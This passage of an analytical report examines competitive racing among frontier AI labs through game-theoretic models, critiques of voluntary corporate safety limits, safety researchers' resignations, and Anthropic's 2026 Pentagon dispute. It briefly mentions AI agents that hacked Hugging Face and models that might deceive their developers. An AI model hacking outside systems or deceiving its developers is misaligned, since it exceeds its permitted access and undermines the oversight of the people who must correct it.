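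The model leaves out much of the AI business, including buyers. Each team chooses its safety level once, and there is a single prize. In the model, precautions can only slow a team down, whereas some of the research that makes Claude safer also makes it more useful.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models frontier labs more closely. Each lab divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research. The labs race through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, a lab puts 50% of its computing power into capability research and 5% into safety, leaving 45% for customers.

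Both using a powerful model and training a stronger one are dangerous. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both dangers. A delay exposes the world to existing models for longer, but it also gives people time to learn more before the most dangerous models arrive. In Gan's main scenario, the extra knowledge matters more than the longer exposure, so slowing down lowers the total risk.

A lab's payoff is:

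payoff = chance of no catastrophe × discount for waiting × (prize × chance of winning it + value kept without winning)

A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the payoff of every lab. The labs compete for commercial leadership, and arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. Among three labs, one that is a year ahead of the other two wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

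Gan then works out how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before labs will accept it. If a common rule slowed every lab equally, nobody's odds of winning would change. Waiting would cost only the discount on later profits, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month. A lab choosing alone ignores the losses that its speed risks for its two rivals. It counts only a third of the danger, so its threshold triples to 0.75%. By waiting it would also fall behind in the contest for the prize, which adds another 7.5 percentage points. In symbols:

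threshold for a racing lab = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a month's head start affects the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. For three labs, the threshold is about 8.3% a month, 33 times the threshold under a common rule. The two thresholds lead to very different speeds.

| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
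|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs, no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A common rule here means a limit on every lab's research speed. The voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 contains no such limit. The best rule, at 0.06%, nearly halts capability research. Progress continues because Gan assumes the labs' computing power doubles every six months, so even a tiny share of it eventually becomes a lot.

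The share of the danger that comes from the contest for the prize, rather than from each lab's disregard for its rivals' losses, depends on which Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to the 6% under the common rule. If labs first count all the losses they risk for each other, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap.

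The order matters because the two forces multiply. A lab that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much relative weight to every benefit of speed, including better odds of winning the prize. The contest also explains less of the gap if AI is less dangerous. When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed from 75% to 25%, the contest explains 69% of the gap if removed first and 20% if removed second, an average of 44%.

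The racing speed is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put 50% of their computing power into research. The model therefore shows only how strong the contest would have to be if labs raced this fast for the prize. It isn't evidence that they do. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no strength of contest gives 50%, because discounting and disregard for rivals' losses alone would push labs past that. The approach also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months.

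The labs' payoff also leaves out customers. Labs get nothing for giving customers computing power, so in the four-lab race every lab stops serving them and puts 95% of its computing power into capability research and 5% into safety. When Gan requires three racing labs to put 25% into safety, they put the other 75% into capability research, again leaving nothing for customers, and the risk falls only to 53.6%. A company that depends on sales to pay its computing bills would be unlikely to do this. The model therefore can't show how safety attracts buyers or how delay drives them away. It measures the incentive to hurry when the commercial benefits that Anthropic's leaders describe are set to zero.

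### When one lab holds back

If one of Gan's three labs slows to the common rule's pace on its own, its rivals cut research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the same limit would achieve if it bound all three labs. Most of this reduction comes from the careful lab adding less danger, since the risk would fall to about 61% even if its rivals did not slow at all.

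Putting Gan's figures back into the payoff formula gives the careful lab about a 1% chance of winning the prize, down from a third. Its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, even though it is more likely to survive. Its rivals' expected payoffs roughly double, since they face less danger and one fewer serious competitor. If all three labs followed the rule, every lab's payoff would more than triple. Companies with these incentives would welcome a rule that applied to all of them but refuse to be the first to follow it.

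In Gan's model, when one lab shows a little restraint, its rivals slow down only if the prize is more than N × (N − 2) times the value a lab keeps without winning, where N is the number of labs. With two labs, this is always true. With three, the prize must be more than three times that value, and with four, more than eight times. If the prize is smaller, the rivals speed up instead. A race to the top is therefore much harder to start among five labs than between two.

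*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a more hopeful view of restraint with a different model. Firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and a larger share goes to speed when the industry's resources are spread over more firms. But if one firm can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. A policy that a company can revise whenever a rival pulls ahead, as Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy allowed, gives rivals much less reason to slow down.

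Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found a critical number of firms above which companies race even though they expect AGI to make them worse off. Some invented numbers help explain why. Suppose success would bring the winner $100 billion, a catastrophe would cost every firm $150 billion, and success and catastrophe are equally likely whoever wins. A firm that wins the race then loses $25 billion on average. If a rival wins, the firm loses $75 billion on average, because it still suffers from any catastrophe but gets none of the prize. The firm would therefore prefer that nobody built AGI, but would rather win the race than let a rival win.

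Competitive pressure may explain why some executives warn of disaster from AI while spending billions on it. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita said that firms may support regulation because common limits relieve the pressure to keep pace with rivals. A company's request for regulation is therefore weak evidence of concern for the public, as is a promise of safety if safety is profitable.

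The same model gives a reason to be careful about limiting computing power. In the model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. When there are few firms, the extra resources also make AGI safer, because the firms put some of them into safety. Above the critical number of firms, more resources make AGI more dangerous. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

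### When rivals can watch each other

Companies can also revise their plans as they see what others do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that can each adjust their speed at any moment to anything from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the leading firm's capability stays at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that level, a disaster can end both firms' profits for good. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

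The outcome depends on λ, a single measure of how dangerous it is to race from a safe start:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace. Either would do better by racing.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and keeping to the safe pace are equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, racing regardless of the rival stops being an equilibrium, and keeping to the safe pace remains one.

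In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, which puts the boundaries at 0.5 and 1. The danger λ is 0.9, between the two, so both outcomes are possible. A firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens gets 0.3448 by racing too. It gets 0.3396, about 1.5% less, if it first keeps to the safe pace while the rival catches up. But two firms that start level and both keep to the safe pace get 0.40 each, 16% more than if both race. Two equally greedy firms facing the same danger could therefore either race or keep to the safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other.

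Safety commitments could matter most in this middle range, by persuading a rival that its restraint will not be exploited. At lower levels of danger, a commitment would not be believable because the firm would gain by breaking it. Restraint works under a wider range of conditions when safety research progresses faster or firms are more patient. But even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can race, racing can still be an equilibrium if the danger is low enough.

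Secrecy makes restraint harder. Firms use new models internally before releasing them, so a firm can race for a while before anyone notices. If safety knowledge advances at half the maximum speed, a firm that races in secret for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. In the middle range, Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint survives only if the delay before discovery is short enough. They suggest that firms could benefit from letting their internal progress be tracked by an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

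Armstrong and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about information because their teams choose once and can't respond to one another. A team that knows a rival is close then has a reason to gamble, and it can't punish the rival for gambling. Frontier labs release models several times a year and can change course between releases, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption fits them better. Their result still depends on the firms agreeing about the danger. A lab whose leaders think the risk is small will race even if its rival would have waited, and with five labs, only one has to do this for mutual restraint to fail.

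Gan found that if every lab published all its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and labs would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and what they publish also reaches foreign competitors, which Gan's model does not include. Labs could instead agree to slow down together, but competition authorities are usually suspicious of agreements between rivals. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics of government intervention who warn that it could mainly protect the leading firms' profits.

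### Rules that bind only some companies

A weak safety rule can leave a product less safe than no rule. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled a supply chain in which a developer builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist adapts it, for example into a medical tool. The two share the revenue. Unlike in the race models, buyers reward safety, so revenue depends on it.

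In a simple case of their model, each unit of safety in the finished product brings in revenue of 2, which the companies split equally. Each pays a cost equal to the square of the safety it adds. With no regulation, the developer and the specialist each add 0.5, so the product has a safety level of 1 and each company makes a profit of 0.75.

If a regulator requires only the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.9, the product's safety drops from 1 to 0.9. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.9 whatever happens, so it stops spending on safety. The developer's profit rises to 0.9, and the specialist's falls to 0.09.

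A rule for both companies works much better. If the developer must reach a safety level of at least 0.6 and the finished product at least 1.2, each company adds 0.6 and earns 0.84. The product is safer and both companies earn more than without regulation. Each had been spending too little on safety because half the resulting revenue went to the other. Laufer and colleagues describe such regulation as a commitment device, since each company can rely on the other to do its part. Their model has no race between labs, so it doesn't cover delays, but it suggests that a law aimed only at the hospitals and banks that use AI could weaken the labs' own incentive to make models safe.

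### When competition makes products safer

Drug companies also want to reach the market first, but they do not generally race to sell untested medicines. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that older industries bear more of the cost of their failures, through customers, courts and regulators. Together these keep competition from pushing safety below a minimum level.

A small example shows how such pressures change a lab's choice. The numbers are invented, and each is the lab's own payoff.

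| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Lab is careful | 10 | 2 |
| Lab cuts corners | 12 | 4 |

Whatever the rival does, cutting corners earns the lab 2 more, so both companies do it and get 4 each when they could have had 10. If customers will pay a careful lab an extra 3, being careful becomes the better choice in both columns. Competition then favours safety, because a lab that cuts corners loses business to one that doesn't. Fines or damages of 3 for cutting corners would have the same effect.

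Sometimes the answer depends on trust. Suppose courts judge a company by the standards of its industry, so that cutting corners costs 3 only if the rival was careful. The 12 becomes a 9 and everything else stays the same. If p is the probability that the rival is careful, the lab should be careful when:

10p + 2(1 − p) > 9p + 4(1 − p)

Even though both labs would prefer both to be careful, each will be careful only if it thinks the probability p that its rival will be careful is more than two thirds. Evidence that a rival keeps its promises can therefore change a lab's behaviour without any change in the payoffs.

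Customers can reward safety only if they can see it. Business buyers can test a model's accuracy, and they buy repeatedly, so a lab that disappoints them loses future sales. Competition should therefore work fairly well for qualities like accuracy. But buyers can't easily tell whether a model would help someone make a weapon or would deceive its developers, and the developers may not know either. Waiting for failures to reveal these dangers is a poor method because a single failure could be catastrophic.

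Liability can help where pressure from buyers doesn't, because courts can award damages to people who never bought the product. It protects least against disasters too big for a company to pay for. Regulation can apply before any harm occurs, but Bengio and colleagues found that only a few jurisdictions were beginning to turn safety practices into legal requirements. Badly designed rules can also increase the danger, and companies may move to a country with looser rules.

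The whole argument is weaker if coming first isn't worth much. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be, citing research that found latecomers often have the advantage because they can learn from the leader's work and mistakes. Anthropic's history gives this some support. It held Claude back in 2022 while OpenAI launched ChatGPT, yet by the third quarter of 2026 it had more revenue than OpenAI. But a chatbot launch in 2022 is limited evidence about the later stage that the race models concern, when AI does much of the research and a small lead might grow quickly.

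Companies can also set minimum standards themselves. In the American nuclear industry, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects plants and spreads good practice. The chemical industry has a comparable programme called Responsible Care. Askell and colleagues report that the nuclear scheme has the better reputation, and suggest this may be because a government regulator can monitor it and impose real penalties.

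## The case against letting companies set their own limits

Critics reject voluntary safety commitments for nearly opposite reasons. Some say a company has no right to decide these limits for the public. Others agree that labs should limit themselves, but think their promises are insincere or too weak to matter.

### Who gave the company the right

The economist Milton Friedman (1970), in *A Friedman doctrine*, made the best-known argument that companies lack this right. It runs roughly like this:

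1. Managers work for a company's owners, who usually want as much profit as they can get within the law and "ethical custom".
2. A manager who gives up profit for a public purpose is spending other people's money. Owners get lower returns, customers pay higher prices or employees earn less.
3. Taking people's money for a public purpose and deciding how to spend it is what governments do when they tax.
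4. Voters can remove a government, and legislatures and courts restrain it. Nobody elected the manager, who would be doing the work of all three.
5. Managers are experts in running their business, and have no special skill at solving public problems.

Friedman concluded that managers should leave public aims to elected government. Owners who want to support a cause can use their own money, and someone who owns a whole business can run it as they like.

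In the earlier illustrative case, a lab gave up $100 million of profit a year by refusing a contract. If the contract was for weapons, Friedman would presumably have seen the refusal as a $100 million tax for arms control, set by a chief executive. The premise about skill is the weakest one here, since labs usually know more about their models than legislators do. But knowing how likely a model is to fail doesn't entitle anyone to decide how much risk the public should accept.

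The modern form of the argument concerns governments as customers and underlies the Pentagon's demand that AI suppliers allow "all lawful uses" of their models. Voters choose the people in charge of the armed forces, legislators write the laws that bind them, and courts enforce those laws. A supplier that forbids a lawful use puts its judgement above theirs, and if that judgement gets soldiers killed, voters can't remove its chief executive. There are only about five frontier labs, so a restriction they all adopted would work much like a law. People who like a cautious lab's restrictions might object if a chief executive whose politics they detest had the same power.

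This argument is stronger against controlling what a customer does after a sale than against declining to sell. A government that can't buy from one company can still buy from another, build its own model or pass a law. Usage restrictions fall in between, because the customer agrees to them by signing but must then follow them. The modern argument also goes further than Friedman's, which objects to spending owners' money against their wishes and so doesn't apply to a refusal that all the owners want.

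### What owners want, and what the law has missed

*Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) assumes that shareholders have ethical as well as financial interests. Friedman's division of labour, in which companies earn the money and owners give it away, works well enough for charity. It can fail when the business itself causes the harm, because preventing harm may be much cheaper than repairing it. In a 2019 talk on the same argument, Zingales discussed whether the retailer Dick's Sporting Goods should stop selling guns even if this lowered the company's value. A shareholder who dislikes gun sales can't use the extra dividend to undo them.

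Suppose refusing a contract costs a lab $100 million and spares strangers $500 million of harm. An investor who owns 0.001% of the shares loses $1,000, and that $1,000 prevents $5,000 of harm. Taking the money and donating it would do more good only if she could find a charity that does more than $5 of good per dollar.

Hart and Zingales propose that companies follow their investors' preferences, and suggest shareholder votes as one way to do this. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Companies Shouldn't Maximize Only Profits*, a vote would also ease Friedman's worry about self-interested managers, because owners who cared only about profit would reject any sacrifice of it. But AI labs' leaders often choose safety commitments without such a vote. Even a unanimous vote would only address the complaint that managers are spending shareholders' money without their consent. Most of the people a dangerous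 model could hurt would still have no say, because votes are allocated by shareholding and they own no shares.

Another reply to Friedman is that the law lags behind the technology. Anything legislators have not yet forbidden is "lawful", and they have been slow to act. In September 2026, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* said the industry's warnings were running into "political intransigence in Washington". Dario Amodei called for government oversight that month. Eleven weeks later, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported no new laws and no real enforcement.

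Friedman knew from the debates of his own time the argument that some problems are too urgent for the political process, and he thought it undemocratic. People who made it, he wrote, had failed to persuade a majority and wanted to get their way without one. His objection is strong when a legislature has debated a limit and rejected it, but weak when the legislature hasn't considered the question or when no later law could undo the harm. Even then, urgency only justifies a voluntary limit as a stopgap, which a lab should be ready to give up once elected legislators have decided.

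### Marketing and regulatory capture

Friedman also thought much of what companies called social responsibility was ordinary self-interest, and described it as "hypocritical window-dressing". Many critics who want stricter limits on AI say something similar about the labs. A company that warns that its product could threaten humanity is also telling customers that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Sceptics have seen the warnings as partly a sales pitch, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

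But many people with no AI model to sell share the fear. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) cited a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. Warnings can also create legal risk for a company. Chakravorti noted that Anthropic told investors its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". Lab leaders probably didn't invent the danger to sell software, though they can believe in it and still find it useful to talk about.

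In late November 2026 Amodei proposed a law requiring risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside labs and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called this "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that these are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and small developers can't. As a hypothetical example, a $20 million audit would take 0.05% of yearly revenue at a lab with $40 billion in revenue, but 50% at a start-up with $40 million.

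Sacks's reasoning applies better to the audits than to the wait. The wait would mainly affect labs whose models are good enough to help build their successors, and idle time costs companies with huge computing bills the most. Lawmakers could exempt small developers from the audits, but safety advocates worry about small models too, especially ones that people can download and alter to remove most safeguards.

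In September, Sacks asked why labs needed the government's permission to slow down, as Bolt (2026) reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*. That is a fair question for a company that says it is moving too fast, but the labs answer that slowing down alone hands the lead to a rival, as it does in Gan's model. They could agree among themselves to slow down, but the conservative site The Patriot Post, in *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), ran the accusation that they wanted antitrust law suspended so they could "form a cartel". If agreements are rejected as cartels and laws as regulatory capture, a lab can only slow down alone.

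The labs themselves say voluntary limits aren't enough. Amodei wrote that the only way to make every company comply "is to mandate it in law". On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for labs to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. These positions put the labs closer to Friedman than to most defenders of corporate responsibility on who should set the limits. Their support for shared rules doesn't rule out regulatory capture, since a company can sincerely want a law that also protects its lead.

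### The people who left

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 counts against the theory that the warnings are marketing. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he left after four months, two months before any of his shares in the company vested. Coxon still had equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, but his statement attacked both companies. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the statement in full. Coxon wrote in it that many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private, suggesting that they understate their concerns publicly rather than exaggerate them.

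Nolan reported that two senior researchers still at Anthropic backed parts of this account. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Samuel Marks wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

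Coxon complained that sincere fear doesn't make a company act responsibly. He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't absorbed what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had, but believed nobody else would act responsibly and so felt they had to get there first. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". His testimony is therefore better evidence of pressure inside labs than of broken promises. He also wrote that so large a gamble "should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (its office chat), which is close to the argument that companies lack the authority to make such decisions.

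In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) likewise blamed competition for every frontier company spending too little on safety. OpenAI's agents had recently hacked Hugging Face, and Benton thought Anthropic had avoided an equally severe incident partly through luck.

David Robinson, who left OpenAI around the beginning of October, had led the writing of safety reports for 12 of the company's launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he criticised OpenAI's methods, writing that the company "has thrived by trial and error", looking for problems and improving its safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that this approach "guarantees periodic failures",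 which he said grow as systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. A company could sincerely intend to follow its safety policy and still fall short of this standard.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). That same week, it shelved a planned release of its Astra model after it failed the company's own safety tests. Robinson left at about the time OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, but TechCrunch reported no connection.

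In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the deep learning methods behind today's AI, published an open letter asking safety-minded researchers to leave frontier AI companies. He argued in the letter, *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, that safety work inside the labs wasn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with shipping the next model. He rejected the argument that someone worse would otherwise win, pointing out that each American company claims to be the only one that would use the technology morally. He also doubted that enough regulation would arrive in time.

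Bengio accepted that there are good reasons to stay at a lab, above all the information and resources that insiders have. He also has an interest in the matter, since LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI meant to be safe by design, wants to hire these insiders. A single departure may only leave a lab with one fewer careful employee. The threat of fifty departures could deter a lab from breaking a promise, but only people who still work there can make that threat.

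Some of the labs' replies to these critics are better than others. One is that a careful company must stay in front, which could be true of one lab but not of all of them. Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI have also argued that safety and capability don't inherently conflict, because more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. Nolan adds that when such models go wrong, the consequences can be more severe. Anthropic's best reply was to delay the start of its next model's training by six weeks, after promising to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Amodei confirmed the delay in November.

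### When a promise tells outsiders something

A promise helps show whether a lab cares about safety when keeping it requires a sacrifice and others can see if it is broken. A lab that doesn't care about safety will still keep a promise that requires no sacrifice, and it can claim to have kept any promise if nobody can see a breach.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab is sincere. A sincere lab would refuse a certain lucrative contract 90% of the time, and an insincere one 30% of the time. If the lab refuses, the observer should raise their estimate to 75%, which is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3). But if refusing were so good for business that both kinds of lab would do it 90% of the time, the estimate should stay at 50%.

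A lab that cares only about money keeps a promise when:

cost of keeping it < chance of getting caught × loss if caught

Suppose a safety promise would cost a lab $100 million to keep, and getting caught breaking it would cost $500 million in lost business. With a 10% chance of getting caught, the expected loss from cheating is $50 million, so the lab cheats. If an outside evaluator raises the chance to 50%, the expected loss is $250 million, so the lab keeps its promise. Good monitoring makes a kept promise weaker evidence of good character, since even a lab that cared only about profit would have kept it. But it also makes the promise much more reliable, which matters more to people who could get hurt.

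The voluntary accord that labs signed at the White House in September does badly on this test, because the labs gave up little by signing and a breach might go unnoticed. Anthropic's six-week delay was probably expensive, but outsiders can't check what the company would have done without its safety concerns. Refusing a powerful customer in public is more informative, since the customer will notice if the company gives in. Coxon's resignation also does well, because it was public and cost him shares. It is evidence of what he believed, but he could still have been wrong.

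Some proposals would make breaches easier to see. In an open letter, 400 scientists, including Bengio, asked for AI breaches to be made public (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). The evaluators that Amodei wants inside labs would also help. They are part of the plan that Sacks calls capture, but they would make it harder for Anthropic to break its commitments.

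### Three disagreements about facts

Much of the dispute is about values, but the views also part on three points that evidence could settle.

The first question is whether safety restrictions lose a company business. If they bring in more money than they cost, Friedman's objection about spending the owners' money no longer applies, but the restrictions are also much weaker proof that the company is sincere. Outsiders have more reason to believe a company whose restrictions lose it a lot of money, though its owners also have more to complain about.

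Another question is whether a company's charter or board can hold it to its promises when they become expensive. Governance that could do this would answer some of Coxon's and Bengio's worries. Otherwise the promises depend on whoever is in charge. Anthropic's listing has made the question more pressing, and critics in McQue (2026), *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, expect the listing to test the company's commitment to putting safety ahead of commercial success.

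The last question is whether rivalry erodes safety. Sacks's suggestion that labs slow down is reasonable if a lab can do so without falling far behind. If rivals quickly take its place, Benton is right that the problem doesn't lie with any particular company, and replacing one lab's leaders with more careful people would do little to fix it.

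## The Pentagon dispute: what refusing a customer cost Anthropic

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's contract terms in February 2026 is the best-documented case of a frontier lab risking the loss of a customer over a safety commitment. The contract had a known maximum value, the customer objected in public, and Anthropic's executives estimated the damage in sworn statements. The Pentagon took its business elsewhere, and the government also tried to stop other customers from buying Claude, so the losses Anthropic reported include both the cost of turning down the contract and the cost of angering the government.

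### From a contract to an ultimatum

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users had looser terms than ordinary customers, and could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence or carry out offensive cyber operations. The terms still prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These two restrictions were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see what the military typed into Claude and had no technical way to enforce the restrictions.

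That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei gave practical reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks. Anthropic didn't think Claude could carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be, and it thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier.

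On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If he didn't, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on the 26th, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

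The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation, adding that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

### What the designation covered

Congress created Section 3252, one of the powers Hegseth used, after becoming concerned in 2010 that global supply chains had left military computer systems open to attack. The law concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. It lets the Secretary keep a company's products out of those systems, including products supplied through a contractor. It doesn't let him ban the company from other agencies or forbid contractors to buy from it for unrelated work.

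The formal designation of 3 March was therefore much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic outside defence (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). The arms maker Lockheed Martin said it would follow the government's direction and look to other suppliers. Anthropic also had to stop working with Palantir, whose Maven system used Claude in the military's Iran campaign (Bloomberg, 2026, *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud*).

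The Pentagon's written case was a four-page memo by Michael, who argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that it had become less trustworthy as it grew more hostile in the press. The first argument weakened in litigation, where Anthropic gave the US District Court for the Northern District of California unrebutted evidence that it can't alter or shut down a model once the military has it. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

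### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had also relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which sends challenges straight to the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one there and one in San Francisco.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin issued an injunction against the government's measures on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them in public, and had given it no chance to respond. She also found that the designation went beyond what Section 3252 allows, because nothing in the record suggested that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military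 faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product.

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to that concern. In April it declined to suspend the designation while it heard the case, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one (case No. 26-1049). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a national-security risk in Claude, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

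The judges disagreed about whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intent. The 2018 law covers attempts to sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, so a supplier could count as a risk because of "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had "nefarious actors" and deception in mind. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, sets out both readings in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and favours Henderson's.

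The rulings rest on different laws, so both can stand for now. The Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own supply chain under the 2018 law, but Lin ruled against the government-wide ban and the attempt to cut contractors off from Anthropic altogether. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably grant it, since in three major cases since 2018 the court had reversed rulings that sided with the executive.

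### The losses Anthropic claimed

The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court* printed a long extract from a sworn declaration by Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief. Rao estimated the damage based on how customers might interpret the government's actions. They might stop using Claude for Pentagon work but keep using it elsewhere, or they might decide that any dealings with Anthropic put their government contracts at risk. Rao thought that defence contractors and others who depended on Pentagon money were most likely to take the broader view, and that Anthropic could lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from them.

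Two other executives gave sworn statements, which Reuters summarised in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Thiyagu Ramasamy ran sales to the public sector and Paul Smith was chief commercial officer. The main forecasts from Rao and Ramasamy were:

| Business at risk | Amount | Who estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | More than $150 million a year | Ramasamy |
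| All public-sector business expected in 2026 | More than $500 million a year | Ramasamy |
| Work for the Pentagon, on the narrow reading | Hundreds of millions in 2026 | Rao |
| The whole company, allowing for some customers taking the broad reading | "Multiple billions" in 2026 | Rao |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some of the business more than once.

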